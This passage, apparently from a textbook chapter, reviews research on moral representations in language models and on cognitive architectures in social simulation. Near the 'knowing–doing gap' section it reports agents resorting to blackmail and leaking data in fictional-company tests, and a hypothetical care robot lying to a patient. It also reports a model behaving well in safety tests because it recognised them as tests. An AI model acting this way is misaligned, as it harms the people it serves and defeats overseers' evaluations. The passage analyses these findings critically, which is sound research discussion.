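v = (average state for care − average state for comparison scenarios) / length of the difference.

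Suppose a state had only two numbers, with averages of (5, 6) for care scenarios and (2, 2) for the others. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A new text with the state (2, 1) would score 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2 on care.

Yu and colleagues tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, the directions separated the moral posts from the comparison material for every foundation, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. Even the largest separation is modest. If both sets of scores followed bell curves of equal width, a moral post would outscore a comparison post about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

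Since the base models already had these directions, pretraining on text must have produced them. Post-training changed them differently depending on the developer. It increased the separation for care by 0.35 in a small Llama model, but reduced the separation for all five foundations in a Qwen model of similar size.

Yu and colleagues then changed the models' states while they answered a questionnaire about moral values. They added a multiple of the direction to the state:

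h′ = h + αv,

where h is the original state and α sets the strength. In the example, adding 5v would turn (2, 1) into (5, 5) and raise the care score from 2 to 7. Out of 70 combinations of model and foundation, 68 gave answers that moved roughly in proportion to the change, upwards when α was positive and downwards when it was negative.

A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, also split the states into many narrower features. In one Llama model, the features for care included one for physical suffering and one for emotional distress. Adding the ten features most closely aligned with a moral foundation usually changed the answers more than adding the foundation's whole direction. Adding either also changed answers about politics and general values.

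The interventions are the best part of this study because they show that the directions affect what a model writes and don't just correlate with it. But the main outcome was questionnaire ratings. A care robot whose state had moved towards care might rate compassion more highly and still nag a patient who had clearly refused.

Yu and colleagues also argue that the separate directions support the theory that human morality has several foundations, against rival theories that reduce it to harm. This seems too strong, because they chose the five categories in advance and built a direction for each. A different set of categories might also have produced separable directions. Bretz and Sun's two models of the trolley problem differ in how motives, emotion and explicit reasoning combine to produce a verdict. Yu and colleagues' results cannot resolve that difference, because they only concern which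 concepts a language model distinguishes.

### What the wording brings up

A patient's notes might say that she "declined" a pill or that she was "non-compliant". A good nurse would treat these as the same event, and ideally a language model would too. Dasdan and colleagues examined how the setting of a moral question relates to activity inside one small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They used Transluce, a platform that lists the neurons that stand out on a given prompt, ranked by activity, with an automatically written description of each. They then used a fixed rule to label some of the descriptions as ethics-related.

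The 54 prompts included general moral questions, role-play scenarios and 31 versions of the trolley problem, each setting one life against five. Fifteen varied the device that diverted the trolley, and the other 16 varied the identities of the people.

Ethics-related neurons made up a little over 5% of those listed for every kind of prompt, but their ranking differed much more. The first one typically ranked third on the trolley problems and ninth on the general questions and role-plays. Some of the highest-ranked neurons had descriptions that matched the setting, such as the device in a trolley problem. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's surface vocabulary may determine which family of features ranks highest, and that the model then produces its answer within that frame.

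The audit by Dasdan and colleagues does not show that framing changes a model's verdicts. If it does, the word "non-compliant" might lead a care robot to treat a refusal as a disciplinary matter. Dasdan and colleagues observed the neurons without altering any, and they note that word overlap or a sensible response to the subject could explain the same pattern. They detected no difference in how highly the ethics-related neurons ranked between the versions with different devices and the versions with different people.

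The model recommended intervening in 19 of the 31 trolley problems, recommended against it in one, and gave no definite answer in 11. It also stated less confidence on several of the versions that varied people's identities. With only one answer kept per prompt, some of this variation could be chance. The figure of 5% doesn't mean that ethics plays a small part in the answers, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things, and moral reasoning could be spread across neurons whose descriptions never mention it.

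### A workspace that nobody designed

The closest likeness to a humanlike architecture comes from Anthropic's research on Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looks for something like the global workspace on which LIDA is based. Its method, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does.

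The method measures how a small change in the state at one layer would alter the model's final states, both at the current token and at later ones. It averages the effect over a thousand varied texts:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer).

Multiplying a state by J estimates the state's usual effect on the final state. The model's output step then converts this estimate into a score for every token, which gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model output sooner or later. The averaging filters out effects specific to one text. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of the state that consists of a few such word-directions the *J-space*.

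In their *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues discuss experiments on a language model's J-space. When the model had to calculate 3² − 2 without writing it out, while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7, neither of which appeared in the sentence. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but it still continued the passage in Spanish.

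So the model seems to use the J-space for deliberate tasks, while it can do routine ones without it. The J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the model's state at any layer. When it was suppressed, the model could still write fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. LIDA's designers had to build a small store of widely available information into their agent, but something with a similar function apparently arose in this model through training.

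Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations when nobody interrupted it, even though the training had not included the good behaviour. After training, words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in its J-space, and removing them largely undid the improvement. If a care robot were similarly trained to say, when interrupted on its round, that a patient had refused and that it should find out why, it might become more likely to find out why without being interrupted.

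This is better evidence about moral processing than a questionnaire, because the same concepts affected both what the model would say and what it did. But it falls well short of establishing process realism. Gurnee and colleagues note that the model has no clearly separate specialised processors competing to enter the workspace, and that information spreads in one pass through the layers, whereas the brain uses recurrent loops. The basic lens also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, so it has no direction for "informed consent".

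Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the brain version of the theory, call the discovery a landmark but list further differences between the model and people. In people, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely or not at all. Later analyses suggested something similar in the model, which settled on one reading of ambiguous evidence, but Dehaene and colleagues think this needs fuller demonstration. The J-space holds about 25 active concepts, perhaps amounting to six coherent ideas, while human working memory is typically estimated to hold three or four items. The model also has no body or lasting memory of its own experiences. In the commentary, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicates some of the findings on an open model, so they do not rest entirely on a company's study of its own product. None of the experiments compared how the model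 and people reach moral verdicts.

### Reading minds by another route

Researchers can also use language models to test whether an agent needs humanlike mental mechanisms to anticipate what others will do, as it might if mindreading depends on simulation. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of language models in two strategy games.

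In the inspection game, the player is an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, while an employer chooses whether to inspect. The employer was a program that tracked the player's choices and accounted for how its own choices affected the player. Over 150 rounds, GPT-5 did about as well as people. GPT-4.1 did much worse, averaging 18.5, but its average rose to 27.8, level with people, when the researchers asked it to predict the employer's choice before making its own.

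The other game was rock-paper-scissors against programs that reasoned to three different depths. The best strategy is to reason one step further than the opponent. As the opponents became more sophisticated, people did slightly worse, whereas GPT-5 improved. GPT-5 also beat the human average overall.

Sohail and colleagues also fitted mathematical models of strategy to the choices. In the inspection game, people and GPT-5 were both best described by a model in which players consider how their own choices influence the opponent. When the researchers used the fitted models to simulate new games, the version fitted to people reproduced all three of the patterns they checked, but the version fitted to GPT-5 did not. It predicted that GPT-5 would change its choice on 43% of rounds, but GPT-5 actually did so on 53%. In rock-paper-scissors, different models best described people and GPT-5, but the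 model that suited people fitted GPT-5 about as well before the researchers applied a penalty for complexity.

The comparison shows that a system can match people at anticipating an adaptive opponent even though nobody designed a humanlike mindreading component for it. This is not evidence that GPT-5 is generally better at understanding people, because the language models could see the last ten rounds and had no time limit, while people had to remember earlier rounds and answer within seconds. It is still unclear whether GPT-5 arrives at its choices as people do, and the researchers could not examine its internals because its developer keeps them closed.

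A strategic opponent is also much easier to read than a frightened patient. The opponent has two or three possible moves, and a player who misjudges them soon sees the mistake in the score, but a robot that misjudges why a patient refused her pill may never find out.

### Human judgements, exaggerated

If the aim is to reproduce human moral judgements, language models now do fairly well on average. Van Duijn and colleagues describe repetitions of the Moral Machine experiment, which had asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models agree closely with the overall human preferences, such as saving more lives. But they exaggerate these preferences, and where people are divided, a model may choose the same way almost every time. The models' choices also depend on the language of the prompt, and they match the judgements of some language communities much better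 than others.

A robot that always gave the majority's answer would treat a 60% majority like a unanimous vote. It would correctly predict the most common verdict but misrepresent how much people disagree, which is often what a hospital most needs to know.

Language models can also amplify human biases. In *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. People often prefer a harm that results from doing nothing to one they cause by acting, and the models favoured inaction even more strongly. Unlike people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A care robot with this bias might answer "no" both when asked whether to call the nurse and when asked whether to leave the patient alone.

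The models were more altruistic than people in problems that set self-interest against the common good, so they had not absorbed every human weakness. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the biases to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. An engineer who relies on this training to remove human failings may therefore add others.

A language model's moral answers also depend on whose judgements it learned from. Delphi, an earlier language model that van Duijn and colleagues discuss, learned from 1.75 million human moral judgements and often gave answers that many people find intuitive. Most of the judgements came from educated crowd workers in the United States. Critics objected especially because Delphi's developers presented it as a possible source of moral judgement, when it mainly reflected what one group of people thought. Designers who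 use a language model still have to justify the step from "people judge this to be right" to "this is right".

### Training a model in one moral theory

Developers who distrust average opinion could train a model to apply a particular moral theory. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) tested whether such training carries over to new cases. The study started with 680 dilemmas, each offering two actions, on which human annotators disagreed. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist and as a virtue ethicist, and chose an action for each. In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier will soon be able to fight again. The utilitarian choice was to kill him, while the other two theories favoured refusing to kill him.

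An and Du then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, separately for each theory. The model received 3 points for choosing the theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other action, and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It also received 0.3 points for each of the theory's characteristic keywords it used, up to 2 points. A wrong choice could therefore earn at most 1 point, while a right choice earned at least 3. This made it hard to succeed on vocabulary alone, but the reward did not measure whether the stated reasons led to the choice.

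Training used 119 dilemmas on which the theories disagreed, and testing used 50 others. The test prompts did not mention any theory.

| Theory | Score before training | Best score during training |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.207 | 0.964 |
| Deontological | 0.207 | 0.657 |
| Virtue ethics | 0.586 | 0.586 |

A score of 0.964 does not mean that the model followed utilitarianism in 96.4% of cases. An and Du first calculated how often the model's choices agreed with each theory, and then converted these rates into shares that add up to 1:

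score for theory f = exp(s_f / τ) / sum of exp(s / τ) over all three theories.

Here s is the rate of agreement, and a small τ magnifies the differences. If τ were 0.1, a model that agreed with the three theories 70%, 40% and 40% of the time would score about 0.91 on the first.

The utilitarian result is still impressive for so little training, since the model had not seen the test cases. But An and Du reported the best score reached at any point in training, measured on the test cases, which makes the results look better than they might on new cases. The deontological score, for example, peaked halfway through training and then declined. All the dilemmas also came from one collection and asked the model to choose between two written options. Doing well on them is different from recognising a moral problem on a hospital ward, where nobody has written out the options.

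Berberich and Diepold recommended virtue ethics for machines, but training a model in it produced no improvement. An and Du suggest that the base model already leaned toward virtue ethics. It may also be hard to teach character by rewarding single choices, because people of different character can choose the same action.

### Judging and acting

An agent can give excellent moral answers and still behave badly. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the *knowing–doing gap*, and illustrate it with a player who correctly predicts that an opponent will play rock and then plays scissors. Similarly, in a coordination game, GPT-4 could explain that taking turns would solve the problem, but it did not take turns when it played.

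Lynch and colleagues (2025), whose work the textbook describes, gave language-model agents a harmless business goal in a fictional company, with access to email and sensitive information. When the company's new direction conflicted with the agents' goals, models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to actions such as blackmail or leaking confidential material. These models did well on ordinary tests of safety and moral judgement. In further tests in 2026, capable agents took actions that nobody had authorised.

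A care robot rewarded for completed doses might answer a questionnaire about patients who refuse medication with a thoughtful paragraph on autonomy. On the ward, with three doses left to give before noon, it might falsely tell a patient who refused that her doctor had insisted. The questionnaire would not reveal this, so developers have to observe what the robot does when a moral consideration conflicts with its task.

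Gurnee and colleagues found that the model's J-space sometimes contained words such as "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and that removing them could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. The model therefore behaved well in those tests partly because it recognised them as tests. This problem has not arisen with LIDA, mainly because no LIDA agent has been capable enough to recognise a test.

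### What designers would still have to build

Language models make it unnecessary to build a complete humanlike architecture just to give an agent everyday moral knowledge. They can already interpret a wider range of refusals than any of the nine systems Hajdas reviewed. But they don't reliably control an agent's actions, so a designer would probably want to combine them with something simpler than a complete humanlike architecture.

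The care robot could use a language model to interpret what the patient says and propose scores for the three duties. A short principle like the one derived earlier would then determine the action, and engineers could check all its possible results in advance. If the patient said she was fasting until sunset, the model could score a later reminder as respecting her wishes, and the principle would still require a call to the nurse if the delay was dangerous. The scores would be the weak point, since the model might misclassify a frightened refusal as a joke.

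Some humanlike structure may be worth adding. GPT-4.1 became a much better player when it was asked to predict its opponent first. Van Duijn and colleagues report that models predict people's views on breaking rules more accurately when a prompt asks them to consider what the rule is for and what else is at stake. In another method, a model proposes several hypotheses about what someone believes and reweighs them as the person acts. This method outperformed leading reasoning models on several tests of mindreading. Simply letting a model reason for longer sometimes made its results worse.

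These additions copy a step or two of human reasoning, and a designer can test each one by removing it. They take much less work to build than a whole cognitive architecture. But an architecture such as CLARION has an important advantage in explaining human behaviour, because its drives and two levels of knowledge are explicit claims about people that experiments can disprove. If a language model gave the same verdicts as people, psychologists would still have to explain how the model reached them, as well as how people do.

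## When does a social simulation need realistic minds?

CLARION's explicit claims about drives and knowledge are useful to psychologists who study one mind at a time. Social scientists more often want to explain what happens when many people interact, such as how a custom spreads or why a neighbourhood becomes segregated. A detailed theory of each person might help explain these outcomes, or the details might not affect them. Researchers can test this by running the same simulation with simpler and more elaborate agents.

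### From individual rules to a group pattern

In an agent-based social simulation, the programmer gives each simulated person a current state, a rule for changing it, and a set of other people whose behaviour can affect her. At each step, the computer applies these rules to update everyone's state. The program has no rules for the group as a whole, so any group-level pattern comes from the interactions. Jager (2017) discusses a classic example, Thomas Schelling's 1971 model, in *Enhancing the Realism of Simulation (EROS)*. Schelling's residents only preferred not to be in a minority in their own neighbourhood, but the simulated society became completely segregated.

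A norm can spread in a similar way, for example among ten nurses on a ward who at first record when a patient refuses a pill but don't ask why. Each nurse has a threshold, the number of colleagues who must have been asking last week before she will ask too. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. In the first week, only the nurse with threshold 0 asks. The nurse with threshold 1 joins her in the second week, and one more joins each week until all ten are asking.

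If a single threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first nurse still asks, but one example isn't enough for anybody else, so the practice never spreads. The average threshold has risen only from 4.5 to 4.6. A survey would find almost identical nurses on the two wards, although all of them ask on one ward and only one asks on the other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter published a model of this kind in 1978, and it shows why social scientists simulate individuals instead of working with averages.

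The example doesn't explain why a nurse has a particular threshold, or whether a threshold is a good description of how she decides. Modellers disagree about how much of this explanation to include.

### KISS, KIDS and EROS

Modellers who follow the KISS principle ("keep it simple, stupid") start with the simplest agents that might produce the pattern and add detail only when the model fails without it. Robert Axelrod, the principle's best-known advocate, describes simulation in *Advancing the Art of Simulation in the Social Sciences* (2005) as a way to discover surprising consequences of simple assumptions. A surprising result is informative only if the modeller can trace its cause. In the ward simulation, it is easy to see which threshold stopped the norm from spreading. If each nurse also had moods, memories and ambitions, the same failure could have dozens of explanations.

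Edmonds and Moss (2005), in *From KISS to KIDS*, recommend starting instead with the most straightforward representation of what is known, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplifying only when the model and the evidence justify it. They call this approach KIDS, for "keep it descriptive, stupid". On the ward, the modeller might interview the nurses and learn that the night shift never sees the day shift at work, and that everyone watches the senior nurse. If she had begun with thresholds, she might never have discovered either fact, because once her model fit, she would have had no reason to look further.

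A KIDS model need not be cognitively realistic. It could describe the ward's shifts and friendships in great detail while each nurse followed a crude rule.

EROS, short for "enhancing the realism of simulation", is about psychology. According to Jager, Rosaria Conte called out the name in reply to a plea for KISS, and participants debated it at a meeting in Cortona in 1997. The main argument is that psychologists already have theories about many of the processes modellers need, so it is better to use one than to invent a rule. Jager adds that rational agents are not a neutral alternative, because a modeller who has agents maximise their outcomes must still decide how far ahead they look and what they do when uncertain about the weather or one another.

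Psychology also distinguishes between kinds of norm that a simple rule can hide. Jager cites research that separates *descriptive* norms, based on what most people do, from *injunctive* norms, based on what they approve of, and *personal* norms, which a person applies to herself. The nurses' thresholds represent only descriptive norms. Conte and her colleagues designed an agent, EMIL-I-A, that can acquire the others. It comes to believe that a norm exists and applies to it, and that others will reward compliance or punish violations. At first it may weigh the advantages and disadvantages of complying, but once it has internalised the norm, it complies regardless of rewards and punishments.

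Nurses who internalise the practice could take it up at the same rate as the nurses with thresholds, one a week, so a researcher with records of only the first ten weeks could not tell which kind of nurse worked there. Suppose the nurse who started it then leaves, and her replacement never asks. Nine nurses are still asking, so each of them sees eight colleagues ask. That is too few for the nurse with threshold 9, who stops. The nurse with threshold 8 now sees only seven and stops the following week, and this continues until nobody asks. If the nine had internalised the norm, they would all have carried on.

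Jager doesn't conclude that every model needs agents like EMIL-I-A. A study of how norms develop in the mind requires an elaborate theory, but he thinks a much simpler treatment can be justified in an applied model that just needs some social influence. One example is a model of how a new product spreads, in which the value of adopting it is

U = βx + (1 − β)y.

Here x is how well the product suits the person, y depends on how many of her neighbours have adopted it, and β is the weight she gives to her own preference. If β = 0.8 and x = 0.3, the value is 0.44 even when all her neighbours have the product (y = 1). With β = 0.2, it is 0.86. EROS can therefore be compatible with KISS when a small piece of psychological theory is enough.

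### Matching the agents to the question

In *When Does Social Simulation Need Cognitive Models?* (2005), the epilogue to a book edited by Ron Sun, the sociologist Nigel Gilbert asks whether a simulation is necessarily inadequate if its agents have little or no cognition. He describes levels in which social phenomena emerge from cognitive ones, which in turn emerge from biological ones. Details at one level often stop mattering at a higher one. An ecologist, for example, doesn't need to know what happens inside cells. By the same reasoning, a social simulation needs a cognitive model only if some detail of how people think has a visible effect on the group.

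Sun (2012), in *Prolegomena to Cognitive Social Sciences*, agrees that some psychological details may turn out to be unimportant, but objects to deciding this in advance. Every social process works through the actions of individuals, and therefore through their minds. He compares the cognitive sciences to physics, which grounds chemistry. His cultural examples are more persuasive. People change a story each time they remember and retell it, so explaining why some stories last for centuries probably requires an account of memory.

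The analogy with physics also supports Gilbert to some extent, since chemists can do a great deal without calculating the behaviour of every electron. A modeller cannot learn from either position which details matter in her own case, but she can test this by replacing one kind of agent with another and keeping everything else the same.

In *Design Versus Cognition*, Carley, Prietula and Lin (1998) compared several kinds of agent in simulated organisations. They concluded that simple agents are enough to predict how a whole organisation performs, but small groups require more cognitively accurate ones. A plausible reason is that individual quirks tend to cancel out in a large organisation, while one odd vote can decide the outcome in a team of three. But when people copy one another, as the nurses do, quirks don't always cancel out, and a small difference in one person can change what everyone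 does.

Apart from the size of the group, a modeller has to consider what the agents must be able to do. The available designs range from if-then rules to complete cognitive architectures. They differ in whether agents can deliberate, have emotions, recognise social relationships, reason about norms and learn. For the ward, the choice might look like this:

| Question about the ward | What the nurses must do | What might be enough |
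|---|---|---|
| How fast will the practice spread? | React to the number of colleagues who follow it | If-then rules |
| Will a nurse persist if a patient won't answer? | Keep a goal and change the plan | Beliefs, desires and intentions |
| Will the practice outlast the nurse who began it? | Hold a norm independently of what others do | Agents that internalise norms |
| Will one angry complaint end it? | Respond emotionally | A simple rule plus a model of emotion |
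| Will nurses discover a better way to ask? | Learn new rules | A learning architecture such as CLARION |

In principle, a programmer could do all of this with if-then rules. But each new ability would require many more rules, which would increasingly conflict and slow the simulation down. At some point, using an architecture designed for these abilities is simpler than adding more rules.

### CLARION agents in a radar task

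Carley and colleagues used a simplified radar task in which an organisation classifies one aircraft at a time as friendly, neutral or hostile. An aircraft has nine characteristics, such as speed, each with a value of 1, 2 or 3. It is friendly if the values add up to less than 17, hostile if they add up to more than 19, and neutral otherwise. Each analyst sees only three of the nine values and makes a recommendation.

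The experiment varied how the organisation made decisions and what information its analysts saw. A *team* follows the majority recommendation. In a *hierarchy*, a manager decides after seeing the recommendations but not the aircraft. With *distributed* information, each analyst sees a different set of three values, while with *blocked* information, three analysts see the same set.

Human groups and several kinds of artificial agent did the task. The simplest agent, SOP, followed a standard procedure based on the sum of the values it could see, and never learned. ELM remembered how often each pattern had turned out to be friendly, neutral or hostile, and always gave the most frequent answer. P-ELM used the same memory but guessed in proportion to the frequencies. If half the aircraft with some pattern had been friendly, it would say "friendly" half the time. Radar-Soar, built on the Soar architecture,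 matched each new aircraft to earlier problems it had learned from.

In *Simulating Organizational Decision-Making Using a Cognitively Realistic Agent Model*, Sun and Naveh (2004) replaced these with CLARION agents. They trained the agents for 4,000 cycles and measured their accuracy over the last 1,000. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions, with the average distance from the human figures in the last column.

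| Agents | Team, distributed | Team, blocked | Hierarchy, distributed | Hierarchy, blocked | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.7 | 50.0 | 55.0 | 46.7 | – |
| CLARION | 59.3 | 53.2 | 49.4 | 45.0 | 3.3 |
| Radar-Soar | 63.3 | 73.3 | 53.3 | 63.3 | 12.1 |
| P-ELM | 71.7 | 78.3 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 17.1 |
| ELM | 85.0 | 88.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 18.3 |
| SOP | 85.0 | 81.7 | 85.0 | 81.7 | 31.3 |

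CLARION, the realistic design, came much closer to the human figures than any other agent. People did better in teams than in hierarchies and better with distributed than with blocked information, and only the CLARION agents reproduced both differences throughout. The research on artificial moral agents lacked this kind of direct comparison with simpler agents.

CLARION agents matched people less closely in specific comparisons than on average. Teams outperformed hierarchies by about 2.5 points among people but by about 9 points among CLARION agents. People also did better in hierarchies with distributed information than in teams with blocked information, whereas CLARION agents did worse.

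Sun and Naveh also had a lot of freedom in producing the match. They list six cognitive settings, including the learning rate and how often an agent relies on implicit knowledge, but had only four human percentages to reproduce. They also chose how long to train the agents, comparing performance after 100, 4,000 and 20,000 cycles, whereas the organisations in the original experiment faced 30 aircraft. Long training is reasonable because people bring a lifetime of experience to such a task, but the right amount is hard to know. As with CLARION's model of moral judgement, a stricter test would be to predict new data, in this case from a new kind of organisation.

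Radar-Soar's result shows why cognitive realism shouldn't be treated as a single quality. Like CLARION, Soar is a theory of the human mind, but its agents did far better than people in three of the four arrangements. CLARION's success therefore supports its particular model of how people learn the task more than it supports cognitive architectures in general.

The people were not very good at the task. An organisation that always answered "neutral" would be right for about 45% of the 19,683 possible aircraft, and the least accurate human arrangement scored 46.7%. The SOP agents, which had no psychology, reached 85%. Their standard procedure is therefore better for identifying aircraft, but CLARION is more useful for studying why human organisations make mistakes.

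Sun and Naveh then varied the cognitive settings. The learning rate and the reliance on implicit knowledge clearly affected performance, while the randomness of the agents' choices had no statistically significant effect. How readily agents generalised their explicit rules also affected performance. One rule they learned was to call an aircraft hostile if every input but one had the value 3, whatever the remaining input was. After 4,000 cycles, the effect of this generalisation setting depended on whether the agents worked in a team or a hierarchy. SOP agents could not have shown this interaction, because they do not generalise. But the finding would be useful to a manager only if it also held for real employees who generalise more or less readily.

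### Scientists and tribes

Sun and Naveh's other well-known simulation concerns academic publishing. They started from a model by Gilbert, who had set out to reproduce some features of science with a few simple assumptions. Gilbert (1997) reported in *A Simulation of the Structure of Academic Science* that the model generated specialties that grew and declined. It also reproduced Lotka's law, under which the number of authors with n articles is roughly proportional to 1/n². If 100 authors have published one article, about 25 have published two and about 11 have published three.

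In *A Cognitively Based Simulation of Academic Science* (2006), Sun and Naveh replaced Gilbert's equations with CLARION agents and got results similar to earlier simulations and to human data. When they changed the agents' cognitive settings, the total number of articles sometimes changed, but the distribution of articles among authors generally did not.

A defender of KISS can take this as confirmation, because Gilbert had already produced the distribution, the pattern that most needed explaining, without realistic minds, and adding them made little difference. A defender of EROS can reply that nobody knew this until Sun and Naveh ran the more realistic version. They can add that the total output did depend on cognition, which would matter to a ministry that wanted more research. Both are right, because they are talking about different results of the same simulation.

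If agents with quite different minds all produce Lotka's law, reproducing the law is poor evidence that any of them thinks like a scientist. Total output would be a better test of the agents' psychology, provided the modeller had not adjusted the settings to match it.

Motives probably matter more when people have to share. Cecconi and Parisi (1998) compared two ways for a simulated group to survive. With an individual strategy, each member lives on the food it finds. With a central store, members contribute some of their food, which is then redistributed to the whole group. Sun and his collaborators later used CLARION agents to simulate survival strategies in tribal societies, and argued that both cognitive and motivational factors are important.

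People's motives could affect whether a shared store of food lasts. If ten people each find 10 units of food and contribute 5, the store holds 50 and returns 5 to each. If one of them contributes nothing, the store holds 45 and returns 4.5 to each, so the hoarder has 14.5 units and everyone else has 9.5. A simulation in which everyone automatically contributes cannot show whether the temptation to hoard would destroy the store. CLARION's agents have drives for both food and affiliation, so a modeller can vary the balance between them and see when agents stop contributing. The results would depend on CLARION's account of motivation, and the modeller would still need evidence about whether members of real tribes respond to hunger and to one another in that way.

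### What realism costs

Realistic agents have more settings, and often nobody has measured the right values. Jager describes a model of littering that he built with a colleague. Each person's concern for keeping the place clean has a weight N. If she sees less litter than she tolerates, N rises by a fraction R, and if she sees more, it falls by the same fraction:

new N = old N ± R × old N.

With N at 50 and R at 0.1, a clean street would raise her concern to 55 and a dirty one would lower it to 45. In the model, people's behaviour changes the street and the street then changes their behaviour, a feedback loop that many psychological theories leave out. Jager and his colleague reproduced the results of a field experiment. But they had no data on how large R should be, or on how people differ in their tolerance of litter, so they had to make what Jager calls "crude assumptions".

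He thinks the difficulty is general. Many theories of behaviour overlap, so it is hard to choose one. They usually describe correlations, but a program has to specify causes, so the modeller must fill the gaps. They also report average effects, but differences between people may determine what the group does, as they did on the ward.

Each extra setting also multiplies the number of simulations needed to explore a model. If Sun and Naveh had tried three values for each of their six settings, they would have had 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Testing each combination once in four organisations would take 2,916 simulations, or about 11.7 million cycles at 4,000 per simulation. A model with one setting would need 12 simulations. Both totals would rise if simulations were repeated to allow for chance.

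The results are also harder to explain. If CLARION nurses abandoned a good practice, the cause might be their drives, their implicit learning, the rules they had extracted, or some combination. A researcher could switch these off one at a time, but this works badly when their effects interact, as some did in the radar task. Edmonds (2023), in *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, questions whether modellers should be expected to understand their own models completely. Some phenomena may have no model that is both simple enough to understand and good enough to be informative. He proposes building models in layers, so that a simpler one can help explain a more complex one.

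This is a reasonable way to study a complicated society, but a model that nobody fully understands needs much stronger validation. If a modeller can't check how the assumptions lead to the result, she has to rely on the model's record of predictions.

### A "fast and frugal" compromise

The remaining drawback is computing time, which increases with the number of people simulated. William Kennedy and Jeffrey Bassett simulated conflict between herders and farmers in East Africa, using thousands of agents and advancing one day at a time for up to 100 years. Practitioners normally consider ACT-R, Soar and CLARION too computationally demanding for simulations of that size. In *Implementing a “Fast and Frugal” Cognitive Model within a Computational Social Simulation*, Kennedy and Bassett therefore looked for a model that needed less computation but that psychologists would still recognise.

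In their original model, a herder scored every square kilometre within sight and moved to the best one. The score was

Q = aT + bH + cC + d(1/D),

where T is the herd's thirst, H is its hunger, C is whether moving there would cause a conflict, D is the distance to water, and the other letters are weights. The anthropologists on the team considered the results reasonable, but Kennedy and Bassett doubted that anyone chooses a pasture with such a formula.

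They replaced it with a method from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who argues that people often consider factors one at a time, in order of importance, and act as soon as they know enough. The new herder checks up to three things: whether animals are dying, whether there is conflict nearby, and whether the herd needs water. Depending on the answers, the family finds a new watering hole, runs away, goes to water or lets the animals graze.

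The two designs can lead to different decisions. The formula might send a very thirsty herd to a watering hole despite a conflict there, because enough thirst can outweigh any fixed penalty for conflict. With the ordered questions, the family flees from a nearby conflict however thirsty the herd is, unless animals are already dying. The order of the questions therefore depends on a judgement about what herders care about most, which someone with local knowledge would have to confirm.

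The herders controlled by the formula tended to huddle around the water, and on long journeys they moved in straight lines at either one or ten kilometres a day. The new herders took longer grazing trips and travelled in looser groups, which Kennedy and Bassett found much more credible. The simulation seemed to run at about the same speed with both, though with the graphics turned off its speed varied too much for a precise comparison.

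These agents are more realistic than the originals in one respect and easier to understand. People may often use simple rules themselves, so a modeller doesn't always have to choose between realism and simplicity.

The evidence is modest, however. Kennedy and Bassett had no data on real herding to compare with the agents' movements, only favourable opinions from anthropologists. They didn't try adjusting the formula's weights to make its herders look more natural. They also hadn't rerun their earlier conflict experiments, so they didn't know whether the new herders would change the results the simulation was built to produce. Both designs gave the same broad patterns of migration between watering holes. If the patterns of conflict also stayed the same, the old formula would have been good enough for studying conflict, even if it described a herder's thinking badly.

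### Could simulated societies prevent extinction?

Jeffrey White, who proposed the ACTWith model of conscience, argues in *Simulation, self-extinction, and philosophy in the service of human civilization* (2015) that a civilisation like ours will probably need large, psychologically realistic social simulations to get past the threats it poses to itself. He is revising an argument by Nick Bostrom, who considered whether advanced civilisations would want to simulate their ancestors. White thinks a civilisation would develop such simulations earlier, to find out how to survive.

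White argues that the threats span several fields. An ecological problem, for instance, is also economic, political and moral, and a remedy from one field may cause trouble in another. Simulations would let people study events they can't safely experiment with, such as a nuclear war, and compare possible futures to see what each would require of them. White thinks these simulations must include realistic motives because political outcomes depend on things like people's willingness to kill and die for principles. He sees Sun's work as a step in this direction, but admits that social scientists have been slow to join in.

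The claim that good simulations are necessary is much harder to defend than the claim that they would help. Governments did not need a simulated population with realistic minds to agree in 1987 to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. White could reply that future threats may be harder to deal with, but he would have to show that diplomacy, ordinary forecasting and simpler models would not be enough.

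Even a simulation of a whole civilisation may not need psychologically detailed agents. Carley and colleagues found simpler agents adequate for predicting large organisations, and the distribution of scientific articles hardly depended on how the scientists thought. White himself says that a simulation should capture only the aspects of reality that its purpose requires. If so, the right amount of psychology depends on the threat being simulated. A model of whether people will obey an evacuation order may need to represent fear and trust, but a model of how smoke from burning cities would affect harvests does not.

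There is also a serious doubt about whether anyone could build what White wants. Kugele, Neemeh and colleagues, in *Virtually Impossible*, argue that researchers can't yet draw conclusions about real people from simulated ones. Stan Franklin, who led the development of LIDA, was one of them, so this scepticism comes partly from a builder of humanlike architectures. They say that simulated people would have to resemble real ones sufficiently in five respects:

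- the mechanisms that control what they do;
- their surroundings and bodily experience;
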